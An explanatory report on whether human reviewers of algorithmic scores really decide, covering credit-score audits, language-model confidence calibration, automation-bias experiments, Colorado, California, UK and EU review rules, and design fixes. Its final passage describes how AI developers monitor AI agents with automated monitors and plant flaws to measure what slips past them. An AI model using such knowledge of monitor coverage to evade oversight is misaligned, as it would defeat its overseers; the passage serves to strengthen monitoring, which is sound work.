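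Rambachan and colleagues used this approach to compare the accuracy of a credit score for richer and poorer applicants. Among funded loans, the average squared error was 24 per cent larger for applicants with incomes below the median. The gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops bounds for rare but severe losses, and a method for finding where money spent on collecting more outcomes would narrow those bounds most.

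Auditors can also try to fill in the missing outcomes. Some applicants refused by Fernhill will borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have records of whether they repaid, although people who found another lender may be safer than those who did not. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studied patients whose treatment decisions determined whether doctors could observe their recovery, and used experts' estimates of what would otherwise have happened. Kozodoi and colleagues used an existing score to randomly assign likely outcomes to rejected applicants many times, then averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in estimating a model's Brier score from 0.031 to 0.007. The method depends on the existing score being roughly right, but in their simulations even a poor score was better than ignoring the rejected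 applicants.

### Combining calibration with decisiveness

To estimate how many people a faulty score has harmed, an audit needs both its calibration error and its decisiveness.

Take the 500 newcomers who have a score of 12 per cent but default at 8 per cent. Fernhill refuses applicants above 10 per cent, so with correct scores the software would have recommended approving them. The number refused because of the error is

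*number of people × share of cases in which the wrong score changes the decision.*

If the score changes the decision in 90 per cent of such cases, Fernhill refuses 450 people because of the error, compared with 50 if it changes the decision in 10 per cent. A calibration check would find the same gap of 4 percentage points either way.

Measuring decisiveness alone is just as incomplete. Another 500 applicants may have a score of 12 per cent and actually default at that rate. If the score is decisive for 90 per cent of them too, it causes 450 refusals, but these follow from the level of risk that Fernhill's managers chose to accept.

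An average over all applicants would almost hide the newcomers' problem. If Fernhill scored 50,000 people and made no other calibration errors, the newcomers would add only 0.04 percentage points to the ECE (their 1% share of applicants times their 4-point error). Average decisiveness could also mislead. Officers may carefully check most borderline files but have nothing to check in a newcomer's short credit history, so decisiveness must be measured on newcomers with scores near the cut-off. The test should compare officers' decisions when the score is 12 with their decisions when it is 8, because a trial that hides the score altogether may produce a different result.

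Both inputs are estimates. If an experiment puts decisiveness for newcomers between 30 and 60 per cent, the error caused between 150 and 300 refusals. If the bounds on newcomers' default rate include 10 per cent, the auditor cannot yet say that the software's recommendation was wrong.

### How sure is a language model?

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be right, and an organisation can use this number to send only doubtful answers to a human. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Somebody who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro,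 scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Developers have since released newer models.

The Brier score also rewards getting answers right, so these results do not measure calibration alone. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78 per cent of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68 per cent of questions, but only 79 per cent of its answers to those questions were correct.

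Because of this clustering, a small change in the cut-off can greatly change how many answers people review. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 for 42 per cent of its answers. If a company sent answers below 95 to a human, raising the cut-off to 96 would add 42 per cent of all answers to the reviewers' work. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. Using the models' internal signals may help more. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated signal of their own accuracy, which is almost unrelated to the confidence they state.

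### Does calibrated confidence help the reviewer?

Experiments suggest that calibrating the number on the screen is not enough to help a reviewer decide better. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people played a card game. They saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could change their guess after seeing an AI system's probability.

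The system's probabilities were perfectly calibrated for three groups of players. The researchers varied which cards the players saw, which changed how well the players' confidence fitted the system's. A good fit means that red becomes more likely whenever both the player and the system are more confident of it. When players had first guessed wrong, those in the two groups with a better fit switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third group. Adjusting the system's probabilities to suit the players improved the third group's results by only about 2 points.

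A miscalibrated display can even improve people's calibration more than a well-calibrated one. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI system that was right 94 per cent of the time, then continued without it. During practice, some saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent, while others saw more cautious ones that understated the system's accuracy. Only those who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their calibration error (the reliability part of the Brier score) falling from about 0.06 to 0.04. Novices tend to be overconfident, and the cautious probabilities seem to have reduced this. Their accuracy improved no more than that of other participants. The paper also cites an experiment, *As Confidence Aligns*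 (2025), in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI system's average confidence, which made the overconfident majority worse calibrated.

People can also learn to correct for a miscalibrated system. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI system's stated confidence whether it was right. Those with an overconfident system judged correctly 55 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 87 per cent in the last ten, about as often as people with an ordinary system. The only scale that many people failed to learn was a reversed one, where high confidence meant the system was probably wrong.

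None of these experiments tested professionals on real cases, and Li and Steyvers' participants learned after every round whether they had been right. A Fernhill officer would wait up to two years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

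## What must a reviewer do for the review to count in law?

A reviewer's work can matter legally at two points. Before a decision takes effect, what the reviewer does can determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply. After a refusal, the person refused may have a right to a second review, which has its own standards. Colorado has written the most detailed rules on both. They take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day businesses must start complying with California's rules.

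### When a score counts in Colorado

Colorado's governor signed the state's new Act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The Act replaced a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. It covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services.

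Most duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* apply only if a tool "materially influences" such a decision. The tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial, and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The second condition resembles decisiveness but is wider, because it includes "meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision. The Act exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. That exemption is generous, because a summary that omits an applicant's best job could keep her from getting an interview just as surely as a low score could.

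To clarify when an output counts, the state's Attorney General has adopted a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, quotes the rules adopted on 19 November. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the law presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding:

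- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct that review
- had enough expertise in the subject

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

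An employer can prove authority with a job description, even if nobody has ever used that authority. Review time is harder to fake if the software records it. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, could not have met the requirement. A decision against the output is strong evidence that the output did not cause that decision, because a recommendation to hire someone is unlikely to have caused her rejection. It is weak evidence about other decisions, since the same manager may have rejected the next candidate because of a low score.

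Employers do not face penalties yet. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement stopped after the AI company xAI sued in April over the 2024 law. According to Staney, a court order keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, and the adopted rules were not yet final on 3 December. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. The Act gives applicants no new right to sue.

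### The standard that Colorado rejected

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two versions of the threshold and invited comments on which to adopt:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is too minor to count | Its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count if they played a significantly larger role |
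| Evidence that rebuts the presumption | The reviewer recorded a judgement before the output was available, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied another fixed rule such as a minimum grade | The reviewer analysed substantial other information that supported the result, and had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis |

According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, Standard 2 would make it easier for businesses to argue that a tool falls outside the Act. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that the department's October draft adopted Standard 2. The evidence Staney lists from the final version also follows Standard 2 closely, with the additions about time and decisions against the output.

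The choice of standard matters because a careful reviewer can still be influenced by the score. Much of the evidence under Standard 1 concerns whether the score could have influenced the reviewer, while the evidence under Standard 2 concerns whether the reviewer did real work. Suppose a Fernhill officer reads Ms Osei's whole file and, without the score, would have put her risk at 9 per cent, but the screen shows 12 per cent and the officer refuses the loan. Fernhill can show that a trained officer with full authority spent 20 minutes on the file and found some debts that supported a refusal. That may well be enough under Standard 2, even though the score changed the result.

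Under Standard 1, Fernhill could have relied on a judgement recorded before the officer saw the score. Here that judgement would have been 9 per cent, which is below the cut-off, so the record would have revealed the score's influence instead of disproving it. A recorded first judgement is therefore better evidence than a record of time and qualifications.

This problem arose in the Dane County bail trial. The judge had the usual case papers, legal expertise and full authority, yet seeing the risk assessment changed some decisions. Evidence that the judge had carried out a proper review would not have identified those decisions.

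AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, objected that Standard 1 would have treated nearly every model output as material, even where independent factors drove the decision. That is probably true of most lenders, since they look at a score for almost every applicant. But a finding that the score mattered mainly gives the applicant notice, an explanation and a chance of review, and does not imply that the lender did anything wrong. A careful lender wrongly covered by the law does some unnecessary paperwork, but if the law wrongly excludes a lender, an applicant may never learn that a score was the reason for the refusal.

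### A second review after a refusal

If a covered tool materially influenced a refusal, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", but only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The Act requires a trained reviewer with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it was based on and the main factors that produced it.

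Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, the organisation must tell the applicant within 30 days of the decision what role the tool played. It must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI may not assist in the review.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* contained further detail, which may differ from the final text. Under the draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation. These requirements address the fear of blame that can make officers reluctant to override a score.

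The draft defined a meaningful review as one that *could change* the adverse outcome, so the right kind of review depends on what went wrong. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that she will not pay. The data include violations of her rental agreement but omit that investigators had cleared her of some of them. Checking the software would not supply that fact, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's own evidence.

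In a variation of the case, all her data are correct, she has no violations and she has always paid on time. The prediction itself looks wrong, so the reviewer should examine the software. If the company cannot fix it, a person must decide the case again from the primary evidence. The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable in severe cases like these, where an irreversible decision denies someone a basic need such as housing. The company could rebut that presumption by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the result.

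A third example seems to conflict with the Act. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The draft requires the reviewer to confirm only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. Since the reviewer considers no other evidence, it is hard to see how this differs from defaulting to the system output, which the Act forbids. The draft may require so little because the stakes of a store card are low, but the requirement of commercial reasonableness already allows for low stakes. A shop could openly decline to do a full review instead of calling this one meaningful.

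For Ms Osei, the right to correct her data may be more useful than a new reviewer. The Act lets people correct the facts behind a score, though not the score itself. Under the draft, Fernhill would then have to repeat the decision with the missing credit limit added. If her score fell from 12 to 8 per cent, the software would recommend approval, and she would not need to persuade anyone that the first officer had been careless.

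### California and the human decision-maker

Colorado's threshold concerns how much the output mattered, whereas California's depends on whether a human really made the decision. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business avoids this definition if the person deciding meets all three parts of a test:

- The person knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
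- The person reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The person has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Colorado's Standard 2 is similar, but it starts with a presumption against the employer because the recruiter saw a score, and California has no comparable presumption. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two "vastly different". California's regulations also apply only to businesses that its privacy law covers, which excludes many small ones.

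California's definition was once broader. During the rule-making, critics objected that it could include spreadsheets, calculators and software that merely assists people, according to the National Law Review. The final version still covers even a spreadsheet if it replaces human decision-making, the Review notes. This is sensible, because a manager who promotes whoever is at the top of a spreadsheet has delegated the decision as fully as one who uses a neural network.

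In 2026, a California senator introduced SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, after the governor had vetoed an earlier version. The bill mainly targets employers who rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, so it matters less to rejected job applicants.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. Parliament replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Article 22D lets the government specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

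A British organisation risks less than an EU one if a regulator finds that its human review doesn't count, because British rules generally permit solely automated decisions with serious effects, while EU rules generally prohibit them. The British organisation must still tell people about the decision and let them give their view, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22B keeps stricter limits for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information.

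The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, written for the older Article 22, explains what meaningful involvement requires. Reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside all the available data and any other relevant factors. A loan officer whose screen shows little besides the score cannot weigh it this way.

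### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of review on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software found signs of fraud. The drivers argued that the decisions were solely automated. Uber answered that members of a specialist risk team had looked at each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court did not find that the fraud signals were wrong, or that a proper review would have kept any driver's account active. Like Colorado's rules, its reasoning depended on evidence of what the reviewers had done.

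As in the German credit score cases, much depended on which side had the burden of proof. If the court had required the drivers to prove that the review was only a formality, they would probably have lost, because only Uber knew who had opened their files and for how long.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as individual decisions. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must do one of the following:

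- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

The phrase is almost the same as Colorado's, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that ranks applicants by predicting their performance from personal data profiles them, so an employer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by proving that its recruiters make their own judgments.

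Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

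These requirements concern what people are *able* to do. A recruiter could have training, an override button and a written warning about automation bias, and still accept every ranking. People who know about a bias can still have it, so a warning alone is weak protection.

Under the Act, these duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026 for recruitment and credit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. It separately proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make one of the exceptions easier to use, but it would not define how much a human must do for a decision to stop being solely automated.

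### One recruiter and a ranked list

Suppose software gives a Fernhill recruiter a ranked list of 60 applicants with a score beside each name. She opens the top 20 CVs, spends five minutes on each and invites eight people to an interview. She rejects the applicant in 15th place after reading his CV, and the applicant in 45th place without opening hers.

If Fernhill were subject to each of these laws, the results would probably be:

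| | 15th place, CV read | 45th place, CV unread |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Presumed influence, which Fernhill can probably rebut if it has evidence of the review | Presumed influence, with no rebuttal |
| California | A human made the decision, so the rules do not apply | The software replaced the human, so the rules apply |
| United Kingdom | Meaningful human involvement | Solely automated, allowed with safeguards |
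| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Not solely automated | Solely automated, prohibited unless an exception applies |
| EU, AI Act | High-risk system | High-risk system |

The laws differ most over the applicant in 15th place. If the recruiter kept no notes and the software recorded nothing, Fernhill would struggle to rebut Colorado's presumption, although she did the same work. In California, Fernhill would face no such presumption, but missing records would make her work harder to prove. Under the AI Act, the result does not depend on whether she opened either CV. If another company produced the ranking and Fernhill draws strongly on it, the ranking itself might count as a decision under the SCHUFA judgment. New York City, by contrast, requires bias audits of many hiring tools.

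None of these tests measures how many people missed an interview because of the ranking. Suppose the recruiter would have invited two of the 40 unread applicants if a better rank had led her to open their CVs, and three of the 12 she rejected after reading if a rank near the top had made her read them more favourably. Considering each applicant separately, the ranking decided the outcome for five of the 52 people she rejected. Three of those five are among the 12 whose rejections the British and Californian tests, and GDPR Article 22, would treat as human decisions. Good records of her review could also exclude those three from Colorado's law.

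The tests are much better at identifying people whom nobody considered. That is a reasonable aim for a law, because an applicant has a grievance if nobody opened her CV, even if a careful reader would have rejected her. But an organisation that passes these tests has shown only that a person did some work, not that the score had little influence.

### Objections from business and replies from consumer groups

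In the October draft, the presumption applied if a reviewer saw an output about the person and the decision was consistent with that output. In the Chamber of Commerce's strongest objection, Crenshaw argues that this "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software will also trigger the presumption. He wants the department to drop consistency as a trigger and rely on the quality of the review.

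He is right that agreement is poor evidence of influence, since the Dane County judge often agreed with unseen recommendations. However, the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer has the files, the timings and the staff. Staney's account of the final rule mentions no consistency condition, only that the employer reviewed the output. The account also lists a decision against the output as evidence for the employer. If that is the full rule, the department removed the trigger that Crenshaw criticised but broadened the presumption.

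The Chamber also wants the department to confirm that tools applying fixed criteria set by humans, such as eligibility thresholds, are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. This makes sense for a rule such as "applicants must hold a driving licence", which a person could apply in the same way. Extending the exemption to a cut-off on a predicted score would be a mistake. Fernhill's managers set the 10 per cent cut-off, but the model determines who falls above it, and if refusal there is automatic, nobody else has any discretion.

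Other objections concern cost and timing. Crenshaw notes that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry group, asked for enforcement to begin in January 2028. It also argued that several draft provisions exceeded the department's authority, including one that would suspend an adverse decision, where possible, during a review. At the October hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

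The request for time is reasonable, since the department adopted the rules only six weeks before they take effect. The Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this does not bind later enforcement decisions. The pause during xAI's lawsuit gives businesses some extra time, but they cannot plan around it because the date depends on a judge. The cost of reviews should also vary with demand. If Fernhill refused 2,000 Colorado applicants a year and 5 per cent asked for an hour-long review, the reviews would take about 100 hours a year. Training reviewers and changing the software could easily cost more than the reviews themselves, especially for a small lender.

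Businesses also want to disclose less. The October draft gives people a right to see their score, and Crenshaw argues that this could expose valuable models and help fraudsters work out how to beat them. He would limit disclosure to the categories of data behind the score. That would not help Ms Osei much, because learning that the score used her "credit history" would not tell her that one credit limit was missing.

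Consumer groups instead urged the department to strengthen the rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, did so jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the hearing. Kerry Thornhill argues in an individual comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, that a right to review "needs more than an invitation to appeal" and that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it.

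Thornhill also asks for records of what reviewers considered. The August draft required organisations to record the evidence available to the reviewer, with timestamps and a written justification. An officer who never opened Ms Osei's payslips could truthfully record that they were available and write a plausible justification from the score alone. A log of which documents the officer opened would be easy to keep and much harder to produce without looking at the file.

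## Which changes make the reviewer's judgement count?

Even an officer who reads the whole file may refuse Ms Osei because of the score on the screen. To make the officer's own judgement count, Fernhill could change what the officer sees, the order in which it appears, and the time allowed to read it. Researchers have tested several such changes, and some that sound obviously right have had little effect.

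The results depend on what the reviewer is supposed to achieve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) name three increasingly demanding goals in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person notices wrong outputs and overrides them. In synergy, the person and the system do better together than either would alone, so the person must also leave good outputs unchanged.

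### Judging before the score appears

Reviewers should be less likely to anchor on a score if they record their own judgement before seeing it. This worked in Green and Chen's experiment on defendants. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in tasks with single, separate decisions. But it also mentions a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three steps meant to force people to think did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

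Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested the remedy on an AI system that became less accurate during the trial, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's help. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that they were right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

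Half the participants saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. While the system worked well, participants were less accurate than the system alone. Once it began to fail, they were more accurate than the system but less accurate than unaided participants. The researchers measured unaided accuracy from the second group's first answers. Only six people mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

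In the last block, participants could be right only by rejecting the recommendation. The judge-first group did so 52 per cent of the time and the other group 65 per cent. This gap of 12.5 points is just over one recording in ten per person. Its standard error, calculated from the published figures, is about 7 points, so the gap in that block alone could be due to chance. The divergence between the groups over all four blocks was statistically significant, but the trial is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

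This may be partly because participants doubted themselves instead of the system. The judge-first group became less confident in their first answers as the trial went on, although those answers did not become less accurate. People who have just committed to an answer also notice every time the system disagrees with them, and after hearing that it is 96 per cent accurate, they may take each disagreement as their own mistake.

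The trial has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so nobody can separate the effect of that mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations. Real faults rarely make a system wrong every time. In practice, doctors also have the patient in front of them, but less time and more distractions.

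Even if first judgements do not protect the reviewer, they can alert the organisation to a drop in the system's accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the two disagree on 26 recordings in 100. If its accuracy drops to 60 per cent, they disagree on 44. A doctor who hears ten recordings might see disagreements rise from three to four and not suspect a problem. A hospital that collected first judgements on 1,000 recordings would see them rise from 260 to 440.

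### Recommendations designed for the person who reads them

Fernhill could also show recommendations only in some cases. Hiding them where officers already judge well makes officers decide for themselves and removes a source of error. Identifying those cases is difficult. A score of 1 per cent suggests a clear case, but the officer may be the only one who can see that the payslips are forged.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, treat this as part of a larger design problem. Developers usually build software to recommend whatever would be best if everyone obeyed it. But reviewers don't always obey, and they often know things the software doesn't. Let R be the recommendation, A the decision the reviewer would make if the software showed none, and C equal to 1 if the reviewer would comply. The final decision is then

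*D = R if a recommendation appears and C = 1; otherwise D = A.*

If a recommendation never pushes a reviewer in the opposite direction, it changes the result only when the reviewer would follow it and would have decided differently without it. The designer should therefore choose the recommendation that is best for those cases.

Suppose 100 applicants look identical to Fernhill's software, and eight of them would default. Half have a guarantor's letter that only the officer sees. One of these 50 would default, and seven of the other 50 would. The group's 8 per cent risk is below the cut-off, so ordinary software would recommend approval. But if officers approve everyone with a letter whatever the software recommends, the recommendation affects only the 50 without one. Their risk is 14 per cent, which is above the cut-off, so the software should recommend refusal.

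McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants and could earn a bonus for a correct decision. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. Participants saw the job but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm used the type but not the job. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76 per cent of decisions right.

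For one personality type, at least half of the applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them. The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring this type, while the "complementary" algorithm recommended against it, on the assumption that participants would hire the engineers anyway. Two other versions gave no recommendation for types where a sensible participant could do as well without one.

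| Recommendations shown | Correct decisions | Departures from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary, sometimes withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, sometimes withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

People with complementary recommendations did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone, which is the synergy Gaube and colleagues describe. They also overrode the algorithm more often than people with ordinary recommendations, so a manager trying to raise the agreement rate would have chosen the worse design. Withholding some recommendations improved on the ordinary algorithm but had no detectable benefit when added to the complementary one. With both changes, a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25, so the theoretically best design may have been too complicated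 for people to use well.

Unlike the researchers, Fernhill doesn't know exactly what each side can see or which applicants are good. To design such recommendations from its own records, it would need decisions that officers had made without a score, and outcomes for people they refused. It would also need officers not to copy every recommendation. If busy officers began to do so, they would also refuse the 50 applicants with guarantors, 49 of whom would have repaid. Fernhill could avoid that risk by having officers enter the letter into the software, although this works only for facts that fit into a form. At least, it should tell officers that the recommendation assumes there is no guarantor, much as participants in the game saw how their algorithm worked.

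### Reasons, explanations and time

If officers must give reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding, agreement is no longer the easier choice, but they may not think any harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on a system after considering why its suggestion might be wrong, though they often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. According to *Check the box!*, making people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations, whereas having two people decide together did not. Participants also did better when researchers warned them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, however, reports that training about the bias, prompts to verify and exposure to failures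 have all had little success.

None of these studies compares requiring reasons for every decision with requiring them only for overrides, and writing more reasons takes time. An officer with 40 files a day who spends two minutes justifying each decision would spend 80 minutes a day on it, enough to read four files properly. Fernhill could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, before the officer knows the recommendation. It should ask for a particular fact from the documents, because an officer could write "income insufficient for the requested amount" from the score alone.

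How quickly people can check an explanation also seems to matter. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. To check a paragraph about Ms Osei's "elevated credit utilisation", the officer would have to reconstruct the calculation. It would take the officer only a minute to check a line stating that one credit limit is missing and that the software used her highest balance in its place. Fernhill should therefore show officers the data most likely to be wrong, even if other factors contributed more to the score.

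More time per case should help too, but the evidence is indirect. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks.

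The same approach could help the Fernhill officer who has time to read only 22 of 40 files. Fernhill could give the officer the 22 files with missing data or scores near the cut-off and, where the law allows it, openly let the software decide the other 18. Those 18 applicants would get no less scrutiny than they do now, and Fernhill would not tell them that an officer had considered their case.

### Known errors in the queue

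Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, and a lighter workload does not make errors more common. Airports address this by planting false threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, so that threats appear more often and screeners can learn how well they are doing.

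Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied the method in a simpler task. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, or an O among Qs, on screens where each target was rare. Adding screens that always contained a target made students better at finding the targets on the original screens. In one experiment, they found 74.4 per cent of those targets, compared with 68.7 per cent without the added screens, and raised hardly any false alarms. The planted targets helped even when students got no feedback on them, probably because they made targets seem more common.

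The benefit was narrow, however. When all the planted targets were Ts, students became no better at finding Os. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at items resembling the frequently planted letter. If Fernhill planted only files with missing credit limits, officers might therefore get better at spotting those but no better at noticing a debt that belongs to somebody else. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing loan files, so even the narrow benefit needs testing there.

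Planted errors can also measure how good reviewers are. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend counting false alarms as well as hits, since somebody who rejects everything would catch every error. They use a standard measure of the ability to tell good cases from bad:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),*

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rated teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs, so d′ is −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.1. Someone who objected to half of all outputs at random would catch more errors, 50 per cent, but have a d′ of zero. The experts caught 55 per cent of ratings that were wrong by four points but only 29 per cent of those wrong by two, so a test with only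 glaring errors would have flattered them.

Such a test has to be fairly large. Gan and Gan estimate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases give a standard error of about 0.25 in d′, which is too large to distinguish an officer at 1.1 from one at 1.4. At one planted faulty file a day, Fernhill would need about five months to reach 100. The planted files should be altered copies of closed cases, and the software must intercept the decision before a letter goes out.

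If a gate selects what people see, planted errors must be inserted before it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for AI developers, where automated monitors do most of the checking and less than 0.01 per cent of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, its monitors flag 60, and reviewers recognise 45 of those. The reviewers recognise 75 per cent of the flaws they see, but the company misses 55 of the 100. The paper cites an American precedent in which samples with known but undisclosed results are tested alongside real patients' samples.

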